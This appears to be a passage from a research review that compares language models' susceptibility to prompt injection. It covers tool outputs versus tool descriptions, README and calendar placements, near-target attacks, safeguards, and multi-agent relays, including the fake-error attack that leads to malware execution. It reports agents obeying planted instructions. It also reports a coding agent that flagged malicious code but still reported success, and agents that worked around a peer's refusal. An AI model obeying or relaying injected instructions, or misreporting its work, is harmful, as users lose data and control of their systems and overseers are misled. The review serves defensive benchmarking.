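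For most models, testing tool outputs alone underestimates risk only slightly. Sakib and colleagues calculated the gap between the attack success rate on tool outputs and the rate on whichever surface was weaker. The median gap was 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1, but it falls to 2.1 without Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points). Those two models also had the lowest attack success rates on tool outputs, so a buyer relying on that test would have chosen one of the two models whose risk it underestimated most.

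To check that the models really respond differently to the two surfaces, Sakib and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 6,830 attempts:

log-odds of success = model + surface + suite + attacker's goal + (model × surface)

The last term in the equation allows the effect of the surface to differ between language models. Adding it improved the fit, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036.4. The statistic would average about 12 if the surface affected every model equally. The test exaggerates the certainty because it treats attempts as independent, but that is unlikely to explain so large a result. The combination of model and attacker's goal explained even more of the variation than the combination of model and surface.

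Five of the models were tested on 403 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and the other eight on 175. This difference could affect the gap between two models on one surface, but it can't explain why a single model's rate changes between surfaces, because each model was tested on the same combinations on both.

However, part of that change could come from whether the agent sees the attack at all. A tool's description is in the prompt from the start, but its output appears only if the agent calls the tool. A model that rarely called the attacker's tool would therefore look resistant to attacks placed in the tool's output. The attack's wording may also matter, since a warning about what to do before using a tool fits naturally in the tool's description. Sakib and colleagues used one main attack text and say that broader claims will require testing others.

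A repeat of the comparison outside AgentDojo used four models and 160 runs. Gemini 3 Flash again obeyed injections in descriptions (100%) and ignored those in outputs (0%), and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to injections in outputs (100%, compared with 50% in descriptions). But Llama 3.3 70B, which had been more vulnerable to injections in outputs in AgentDojo, was now more vulnerable to those in descriptions (75%, compared with 25% in outputs). Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the results suggest that where a model is more vulnerable can change with the task.

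Within AgentDojo, each model's riskier surface was fairly consistent across suites. Sakib and colleagues identified it in three suites, predicted that it would be the same in the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of 52 cases. Always choosing the tool's output would have been right about 65% of the time, which falls within the 95% confidence interval for their method (59.6% to 92.3%), so the method's advantage is uncertain. Predictions based only on other developers' models did worse than simply testing tool outputs. A short trial of the model itself was more useful, since testing five combinations of task and goal on both surfaces recovered about 73% of the extra risk that a full test of both would reveal.

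Defences can also work on one surface and fail on the other. In a smaller test with three models on banking tasks, repeating the user's request lowered the ASR for tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR for tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped every attack on both surfaces, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

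### README files, calendars and other places

Tool outputs come from many places, such as emails, source code and calendar entries. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted identical text in 36 places across three sets of long tasks (coding, tool use and office workflows). Their rates cover only runs in which the agent read the planted text.

GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as it obeyed the same instructions in a code or data file. How often it obeyed also depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. It obeyed README instructions to list every file 86% of the time and to add insecure database code 79% of the time. It never obeyed an instruction to delete a system file.

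When the same instructions were in a tool's description, GPT-5.4 obeyed them 67% to 100% of the time for six of the seven goals. This supports Sakib and colleagues' result for GPT-5.4, with different tasks and a different attack text, and makes it less likely that their result came entirely from GPT-5.4 failing to call the attacker's tool.

An attack's position within a document can also affect how often it succeeds. In the tool-use tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start of a document and 51.2% at the end. In the coding tasks, position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 (12.6% compared with 13.0%).

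The most effective place to put an injected instruction differed between models. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most susceptible to instructions in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most susceptible to those in shared documents and calendar entries. A test that used only web pages could therefore make GPT-4o look worse relative to Gemini than a test that used only calendar entries.

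Averaged over all the places, however, the order of the models was quite stable between coding and workflow tasks:

| Model | Workflow | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% | 67.0% | 19.3% |
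| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

Of the 21 pairs of models with results for both coding and workflow tasks, 18 kept their order. The other three pairs involved only GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models, all of which almost never obeyed an attack. GPT-5.6 changed places with each Claude model, and the Claude models tied on coding. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because on these tasks the Claude models ran in Anthropic's agent kit and the others ran in OpenAI's. In the tool-use tasks, all the models ran in the same scaffold.

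GPT-5 mini is an exception to this stability. It was the second most susceptible model in the coding and workflow tasks, but no attack on it succeeded in the tool-use tasks. Most of the tool-use rates are too low to rank the models, and they may reflect the attack more than the models. Guo, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker on GPT-4o, then tried its attacks on GPT-5.4 in 30 tool-use tests. Its attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time, while three standard templates inserted in the same places never succeeded.

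### Attacks that stay close to the user's task

In many of AgentDojo's attacks, the injected instruction is unrelated to the user's request, such as an instruction to change a password when the user asked about a payment. A model could learn to reject obvious changes of subject and still accept a small change to the task it is already doing. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTBench, a benchmark built to test this.

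In one of Gong and colleagues' tasks, the user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment for the usual amount, starting on 1 April. The ordinary attack, which they call a fixed-target attack, is an instruction to change the user's password. The "near-target" attacks are instructions to make the payment on 2 April or to send 51.0 instead of 50.0. A language model writes the near-target attacks from the correct answer, and the researchers check that the result would be wrong or harmful. Every model faces the same attacks, with three attempts at each place where it reads planted text.

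Gong and colleagues tested seven models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded (ASR@3). The near-target columns are for attacks that cause an error:

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed target | AgentDojo, near target | AgentDyn, fixed target | AgentDyn, near target |
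|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 1.0% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |

Near-target attacks succeeded far more often than fixed-target attacks against every model. GLM-5.3 resisted every fixed-target attack on AgentDyn, but near-target attacks succeeded against it in 41.0% of cases. Some of the increase may be due to scoring, because a fixed-target attack had to change the final state of the environment, while a near-target attack could count as a success as soon as the agent made the wrong tool call. The attacks also vary in how much harm they do, since a payment made a day late matters less than a stolen password.

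To see whether the order of the models also changed, we can compare each pair of models under the two kinds of attack. Kendall's tau-b is a version of tau that allows for ties:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(n − t₁)(n − t₂)]

C is the number of pairs in the same order under both attacks, D is the number in opposite orders, and n is the total number of pairs, here 21. t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs tied under each attack. The near-target attacks produce no ties.

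| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 16 | 8 |
| Pairs in opposite orders | 2: Sol with GLM and DeepSeek | 9: SecAlign with Sol, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi; Sol with GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi; Gemini with GLM and Kimi |
| Pairs tied under fixed-target attacks | 3: Opus, Gemini and Kimi with one another | 4: Opus, GLM and Kimi with one another; Gemini with DeepSeek |
| Tau-b | 14 / √(18 × 21) = 0.72 | −1 / √(17 × 21) = −0.05 |

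The model orders under the two kinds of attack agree well on AgentDojo and not at all on AgentDyn. The fixed-target success rates on AgentDyn are too low to show that resistance to one kind of attack is unrelated to resistance to the other. Out of about 100 cases per model, fixed-target attacks succeeded in six for Meta-SecAlign, two for GPT-5.6 Sol, one each for Gemini and DeepSeek, and none for the other three models. One or two chance successes could rearrange most of that order.

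The fixed-target order is also inconsistent across similar tasks. Its tau-b between AgentDojo and AgentDyn is only 0.17, compared with 0.62 for the near-target order, so its disagreement with another test means little. Gong and colleagues tested models on ordinary document tasks, such as summarising a text, with about 1,400 cases per model. On those tasks, the fixed-target and near-target orders agree again, with a tau of 0.71.

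Even the higher values are uncertain, because they come from only seven models. If two orders were unrelated, tau would fall between about −0.6 and 0.6 in 95% of such comparisons. Reasoning settings also differed, since Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the two weakest models against near-target attacks on AgentDojo, and used a low setting for the other models that have one.

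### Claude models in browsers, code and graphical interfaces

In Anthropic's own results, Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Claude Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but worse in Anthropic's browser test. On the benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. For the browser test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates of 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5 when the models had no additional safeguards.

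Sonnet 5 may be better at handling web pages, but both gaps are small enough for chance to matter. The gap of 3.9 percentage points on Gray Swan's benchmark equals about one of its 28 scenarios, and the gap of 2.8 points in the browser test equals three or four of its 129. Replacing a few scenarios in either test could put the two models in the same order on both.

A buyer may never use the model without safeguards. In products such as Claude Cowork, a feature called Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it and blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. With Auto Mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test, so its disadvantage without safeguards is a poor guide to a Cowork user's risk.

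Safeguards can also change the order of models. Anthropic tested four older Claude models in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

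Haiku 4.5 had the second-lowest rate without safeguards and the highest with them. However, the half-point gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in the last column could be due to chance, given that each figure is based on between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in all three columns. The weakest model with the improved safeguards did much better than the strongest model without them, so the safeguards made more difference than the choice of model.

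The kind of work can matter even more. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but VentureBeat reports that a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. It also reports that the attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so they are imprecise, but the difference from zero in the coding environment is far too large to be chance.

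A perfect score in a coding test therefore doesn't predict how a model will do in a graphical interface. Anyone planning to use a model for both coding and graphical interfaces needs a separate comparison for each.

### Large gaps and near-ties

Models with similar results in one test often change order in another. In Sakib and colleagues' results, 23 pairs of models were less than ten percentage points apart when attacks were placed in tool outputs. Eleven of these pairs reversed order when attacks were placed in tool descriptions, about as many as expected by chance. A buyer choosing between models with similar rates should therefore treat them as tied and choose on price or ability, or test them on the work they will do.

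A wide gap between two models is better evidence that their order will hold, but it isn't a guarantee. Of the 55 pairs that were at least ten points apart on tool outputs, 24 still reversed when the attack moved to the tool's description. Ten of those 24 include Gemini 3 Flash. Excluding that model, 14 of 45 wide-gap pairs reversed (31%), compared with 10 of 21 narrow-gap pairs (48%). Moving the attack this way is a severe test because it changes both where and when the model reads the text.

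Large gaps between models held up better when the tasks changed and the attack arrived through ordinary content. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions in about two thirds of the coding and workflow runs in which it read them, while GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models did so in less than 3%. On NTBench, near-target attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, of the seven models tested. This held on both agent benchmarks and the document tasks, whether the attack was meant to cause an error or a harmful result, though the order of the two models changed.

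Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use, as well as on Gray Swan's benchmark. That consistency makes the difference between the two generations more convincing than a larger gap on a single test would.

Which reversals matter depends on what an attacker can reach. A company that writes all its own tools and lets its agent read outside email can largely ignore results for tool descriptions, because outsiders can't edit them. GPT-5.4's perfect score on tool outputs is relevant here, though it still needs checking against stronger attacks. A company that installs tools from many suppliers should compare models by their rate on the weaker of the two surfaces. Compared with a ranking based on tool outputs alone, this changes the order of 15 of the 78 pairs of models that Sakib and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 Flash falls from second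 best to least safe of the 13.

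## Whether single-model rankings predict rankings in multi-agent systems

Moving an attack from a tool's output to its description can reverse the susceptibility ranking of many models. A multi-agent pipeline changes more than that, because much of what its agents read comes from other agents. No published study seems to have ranked the same models both alone and inside a pipeline, then correlated the two rankings. Several studies cover parts of the question, and they give reasons to doubt that single-model rankings predict multi-agent ones.

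### What a single-model test leaves out

A developer might split an email assistant into a reader, which summarises the inbox, and an executor, which acts on the summary. A single-model test measures whether one agent obeys a planted instruction, but the reader can pass the instruction to the executor just by including it in the summary. A model that would never follow the instruction may still report it, because a good summary includes what the emails contain.

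The executor receives the instruction from another agent. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in web pages may be less cautious about a request from another agent, especially if its system prompt tells it to carry out such requests.

For a pipeline with these two roles, the ASR is:

pipeline ASR = r × e

Here r is the share of planted instructions that the reader passes on, and e is the share of those that the executor obeys. The figures below are invented, and each pipeline uses one model in both roles:

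| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR when tested singly | 2% | 8% |
| Passed on as reader (r) | 50% | 10% |
| Obeyed as executor (e) | 60% | 40% |
| Pipeline ASR | 30% | 4% |

Model A is four times as resistant as Model B when tested alone, but more than seven times as susceptible in the pipeline. With the same single-model score of 2%, Model A would still be the safer model in the pipeline if it passed on only 5% of instructions and followed 20% of those, because its pipeline ASR would then be 1%.

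In this example, the choice of reader matters more than the choice of executor. The ASR is 20% with Model A as reader and Model B as executor, and 6% with the roles exchanged. A developer who can replace only one model should therefore replace the reader. A longer chain would widen the gap between the two models. If two readers summarise in turn before the executor acts, the ASR becomes 15% for Model A and 0.4% for Model B, provided that an instruction is no more likely to survive the second summary than the first.

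Multiplying r by e is safe if the tester measures e on the messages that the reader really passes on. If the tester measures the two roles separately, the multiplication assumes that they are independent, so that the attacks a reader lets through are no more or less persuasive than the rest. When the rates vary from attack to attack, the exact formula is:

pipeline ASR = mean(r) × mean(e) + cov(r, e)

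The covariance is positive if the attacks most likely to remain in the summary are also the most likely to succeed afterwards. Suppose half the attacks are forceful and half are weak. Model A passes on 90% of the forceful attacks and 10% of the weak ones, and it obeys 90% of forceful attacks and 30% of weak ones. Its averages are still 50% and 60%, but its pipeline ASR is 42% instead of the 30% given by multiplying those averages.

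The reversal in the table doesn't depend on assuming independence. With these averages, Model A's pipeline ASR is at least 10% and Model B's is at most 10%, so at worst the two models tie. However, this calculation ignores rewording. If the reader rephrases an instruction, the executor's response to the original phrasing is no longer the right figure to use.

### Following an attack through a relay

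In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique code in each planted instruction and logged how far the code travelled, to find out where attacks stop. The instruction told the agent to send a report containing the code to the attacker's address. Wang tested five models, as single agents and in a two-agent relay, over 950 runs, some of them without attacks. In the relay, one agent opens a poisoned web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and the other reads the memory and sends a report.

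The table gives successful attacks out of all attempts without defences. The same model plays both roles in the relay:

| Model | One agent, planted memory record | One agent, tool output | One agent, told to raise its own privileges first | Two-agent relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12/12 | 8/8 | 0/28 | 8/8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0/24 | 8/8 | 1/28 | 8/8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0/36 | 0/36 | 1/36 | 3/20 |
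| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

The paper's abstract links Claude's score of 0 out of 164 to the step where the agent writes its summary, but that score covers all the attacks on the two Claude models, and only 40 of those runs used the relay. None of the 40 summaries contained the code, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. GPT-4o-mini's 53% is also an overall rate, and in the relay the model passed on the code in all eight runs.

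Whenever the code reached the shared memory in this relay, the attack succeeded. All the differences between models therefore arose when the first agent wrote its summary. The code is an imperfect marker, because a run would appear clean in the log if the summary kept the instruction but dropped the code.

These results are the closest available comparison of single-agent and pipeline rankings. Across the three single-agent tests combined, the attack success rate is 42% for GPT-4o-mini, 15% for DeepSeek, 0.9% for GPT-5-mini and zero for both Claude models. No pair of models reverses order in the relay, although GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek tie there, and Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings is 0.94. If the relay results were assigned to the models at random, the chance of seeing no reversals would be 1 in 30. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only five models from three developers.

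The agreement also depends on which single-agent test is used. Tau-b with the relay ranking is 0.87 when the text is planted in tool outputs and 0.53 when it is planted in memory records. DeepSeek was as safe as Claude in the memory-record test but failed in every run of the relay. A single-model test is more likely to predict a pipeline's results if the planted text enters through the same surface in both.

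### Who wrote the text in memory

Wang also tried pairs of different models, with the planted instruction at the end of a PDF. Each pair had only three runs:

| Writes the summary | Reads it and acts | Code reached memory | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 3/3 | 3/3 |
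| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek Chat | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack when tested alone, but obeyed two of the three attacks that GPT-4o-mini passed to it. Wang suggests that Claude models filter out planted instructions when they write to memory but not when they read from it, though he describes the evidence for this difference as pilot-scale. He recommends giving the summarising role to a model that has proved safe in that role.

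His single-agent results don't fit that explanation well. When the attacker had planted a record directly in memory, Haiku read it in 20 runs and never obeyed it. DeepSeek never obeyed such a record in 24 runs, but it obeyed all six times in the table when an agent had written the text. Whether these two models obey seems to depend on who wrote the memory, or how the writer reworded the instruction, rather than on the act of reading. The source documents also differed, so neither explanation is certain.

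GPT-4o-mini shows the opposite pattern. It obeyed all 12 planted memory records and all three instructions in DeepSeek's summaries, but none of the three in its own summaries. Wang thinks DeepSeek may have copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini softened it. If so, Haiku still obeyed the softened version twice. Three runs per pair are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that one obedience rate per executor isn't enough, because the rate may depend on which model wrote the message.

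### Requests from a fellow agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested peer requests on many more models in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*. They tried to make agents install malware by giving the command directly to an agent with terminal access, by hiding it in a document that such an agent retrieved, and by having one agent send it to another that had terminal access.

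The paper exists in two versions with very different headline figures:

| | Early version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 17 | 18 |
| Malicious prompts per model in each test | 1 | 6 |
| Models that obeyed a direct request | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Models that obeyed a poisoned document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Models that obeyed a fellow agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The figures differ between versions because the test changed, not because the models became weaker. The current version counts a model as vulnerable if any of six prompts works, so each model has six chances to fail instead of one. It also adds two models and removes one. Both sets of figures are correct for their own test, but neither measures the share of attacks that succeed.

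A test that every model fails can't rank them. All 18 models tie at 100%, and a rank correlation with such a test is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This doesn't mean that the models are equally susceptible to peer requests, only that the pass mark is too strict to separate them. The number of successful prompts still contains some information, as these nine models show:

| Model | Direct, out of 6 | Document, out of 6 | Fellow agent, out of 6 |
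|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Across all 18 models, about 74% of attempts succeeded through direct requests, 58% through a document and 81% through a fellow agent. The early version's large gap between direct requests and those through a fellow agent therefore mostly disappears on average, but it remains large for the models that best resisted direct requests.

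Single-model rankings only weakly predict rankings in multi-agent systems. Spearman's rho is about 0.37 between the document and peer counts (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.7) and about 0.48 between the direct and peer counts (just above zero to 0.8). Every model obeyed a peer four, five or six times out of six, so the result on a single prompt can move a model past half of the others, which alone would weaken any correlation.

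The early version gives even less support for predicting multi-agent rankings from single-model ones. Seven of the eight models that resisted the poisoned document obeyed a peer agent, as did seven of the nine that fell for the document. Resisting the document therefore gave no sign that a model would resist a peer. However, one prompt per model is a noisy measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the peer's request in the early test but obeyed five of the six in the current one.

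Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the high peer rates to trust between agents, but their design changes more than the sender. The hidden document text contains odd spellings and demands, such as to run the command without asking for confirmation, which might alert a model. The peer agent sends only the command. The executor's system prompt also states that other agents call on it to complete operations, so the peer's request looks like its assigned work. A fairer test of trust would keep the wording and system prompt the same and change only the apparent sender.

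A second agent can also make an attack harder. In a further test with three models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds. A single agent could still run the malware, because it copied the attacker's whole text, including an extra command, into the address field. In the two-agent version, the executor took only the address and dropped the rest, so every attack failed. When the tool was instead a file-search program with an option to run commands, the attack worked again on all three models in the two-agent version.

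### Different models in the same multi-agent system

Some attacks work only because agents report to one another. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied one that takes advantage of error messages:

1. The user asks the system to open a file or web page.
2. The page contains a fake error, which claims that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it.
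3. The agent that opened the page reports the error to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work.
4. The orchestrator, trying to complete the user's request, tells a code-running agent to run the file.
5. The file gives the attacker control of the computer.

In this attack, the instruction reaches an agent as another agent's report of a problem, so no agent has to accept an obvious command from an unknown source. Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time in the same systems. A model could therefore resist those templates almost perfectly and still be easy to exploit with this attack.

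Triedman and colleagues ran four models in several systems. The top four rows below give the ASR for a web page that leads the agents to download and open the malicious file. The last row is for a user who openly asks the system to do the same harm:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
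| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, average over systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

The models' ranking on direct requests is the exact reverse of their ranking in MetaGPT. GPT-4o refused most direct requests, but its pipeline ran the file more often than any other model's. With four models, an exact reversal would happen by chance 1 time in 24, so this is only weak evidence of a general rule. The direct requests also ran inside the multi-agent systems and came from the user, so this isn't a comparison with single-agent prompt injection.

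The ranking of models also changed with the multi-agent system and the kind of input. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the least resistant models in Magentic-One and among the most resistant in MetaGPT. In Magentic-One, a malicious local file worked 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 35% on GPT-4o-mini, while a malicious web page worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 88% on GPT-4o-mini. These are all older models, so their individual scores matter less now than how much those scores varied between systems and inputs.

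Recognising an attack doesn't protect the system if the agent doesn't pass the warning on. In several runs, the coding agent identified the malicious code and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that browses files wrote some itself with a note not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. A single-model test that rewarded warnings or refusals would have overestimated the safety of the whole system.

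Triedman and colleagues also exchanged the orchestrator and the other agents separately in a system called CrewAI:

| Orchestrator | Other agents | ASR, local file | ASR, web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 43% |

For local files, the orchestrator mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator lowered the ASR by 38 or 22 percentage points, depending on the other agents. Making the same replacement in the other agents raised it by 2 or 18 points, depending on the orchestrator. Discussing a related attack that steals data, Triedman and colleagues suggest that better orchestrators carry out long attacks more reliably.

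The web results are harder to predict, because both mixed systems were safer than either system built on one model. Switching the other agents from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini halved the ASR under a GPT-4o orchestrator but more than doubled it under a GPT-4o-mini orchestrator. If each role had its own fixed success rate, as in r × e, the switch would have changed the ASR by the same factor under both. Testing each model separately in each role would not have revealed this, so the particular combination needs its own test.

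### Ten models under several ways of working together

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of models under prompt injection in fixed multi-agent systems. It tests ten models on the same tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with four specialised agents in each system. The systems differ in how the next agent to act is chosen. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator plans and assigns the work. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm, each agent chooses its successor.

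The table gives the ASR when planted text reached the agents through tools or other outside sources, with 50 cases for every figure:

| Model | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 4% | 18% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 50% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 78% | 52% |
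| GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 48% | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 80% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 58% | 74% | 64% |

The models' rates varied greatly between systems, but their ranking varied less. Spearman's rho is 0.76 between Magentic-One and Round Robin, 0.75 between Magentic-One and Swarm, and 0.84 between Round Robin and Swarm. The ranking in one multi-agent system therefore predicted the rankings in the others fairly well, within the same framework (AutoGen) and for the same kind of attack.

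In Magentic-One, the models' ranking on planted text did not predict their ranking on two other attacks. Its rank correlation (rho) was −0.08 with the ranking for malicious instructions added to the user's own request, and −0.13 with the ranking for a sabotaged agent, whose system prompt the attacker had rewritten. With only ten models, the true correlations could be moderate in either direction, but these results give a buyer no reason to use one ranking in place of another.

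Changing the framework can also change one model's score a lot. Kavathekar and colleagues give each system an overall safety score out of 100, covering all their attacks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.9 in AutoGen's sequential system, Round Robin, and 91.5 in CrewAI's sequential system, partly because it refused more often in CrewAI. Among the seven models with scores in both systems, rho between the two sets of scores is 0.32. Without Llama 3.1 8B, it rises to 0.83.

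A low attack success rate in *TAMAS* doesn't always mean that the model resisted. With GPT-4o in Magentic-One, 90% of the planted-text cases were classed as failed attempts at the harmful task and only 2% as refusals. Kavathekar and colleagues report no matching single-agent runs in their main results, so readers can compare the pipelines with one another but not with the models on their own.

### The missing test

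Researchers have called for better measurements of multi-agent security. Sharma and King (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, proposed stress tests for attacks that spread because agents trust each other's output. *ACIArena* (2026) is a benchmark for such attacks, and its literature review notes that the best-known agent security benchmarks mainly test single agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found too little research on some threats, including collusion between agents.

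More multi-agent benchmarks won't answer the question about rankings unless they include the same models running singly. A suitable test would go as follows:

1. Choose at least a dozen models from several developers, and fix the attacks, tasks, tools and number of attempts.
2. Run each model as a single agent that both reads the planted text and has the tools to act on it. Place the text on the surface where it would enter the pipeline.
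3. Run the pipeline with the same model in every role.
4. Choose one reference model for the pipeline. Put each of the other models in the reader's role while the reference model acts as executor, then do the same for the executor's role.
5. Log how far each attack gets: whether the reader saw it, whether the message kept it, whether the executor saw it, whether the executor began to obey, and whether the attacker reached the goal. Check the meaning of each message as well as looking for a code.
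6. Save some of the messages and replay them to every executor, labelling the same words once as a document and once as a fellow agent's request.
7. Calculate the rank correlation between the single-agent and pipeline results, with an interval that allows for the choice of both scenarios and models.

Changing every role together (step 3) most closely matches a company switching its whole system to another model. Changing one role at a time shows which position caused a reversal, and replaying messages separates trust in a peer from the effect of rewording. With 12 models and two roles, the plan needs 46 configurations: 12 single agents, 12 uniform pipelines and 11 changes in each role. Testing every pair would take 144 pipelines as well as the single agents. A smaller sample of mixed pairs would still be worthwhile because the CrewAI results show that some combinations behave unexpectedly.

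The number of models limits the result as much as the number of runs does. Without ties, Spearman's rho for n models is:

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For six models, rho is 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result is still significant if two separate pairs of neighbouring models swap places, but not if one model moves two places, which lowers rho to 0.83.

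Even a high correlation would be imprecise with so few models. If the models are independent, an observed rho of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.98 with six models and 0.54 to 0.92 with 20.

The tester should also repeat the single-agent and pipeline tests to measure how consistent each one's ranking is. If each test correlates at 0.8 with its own repeat, the correlation between the two tests will be about 0.8 even if the true rankings are identical. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then mean that the true rankings are more similar than 0.6 suggests, whereas the same value from two very consistent tests would mean that the pipeline changes the models' true order.

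A correlation can also be high because a few very weak models come last in both tests, which doesn't much help someone choose among the strongest. The tester should report separately whether the models with the lowest single-agent rates also have the lowest pipeline rates. If they don't, the tester can use the log to find out whether they passed instructions on or obeyed them, and a buyer can test the shortlisted models in the role where the failures occurred.
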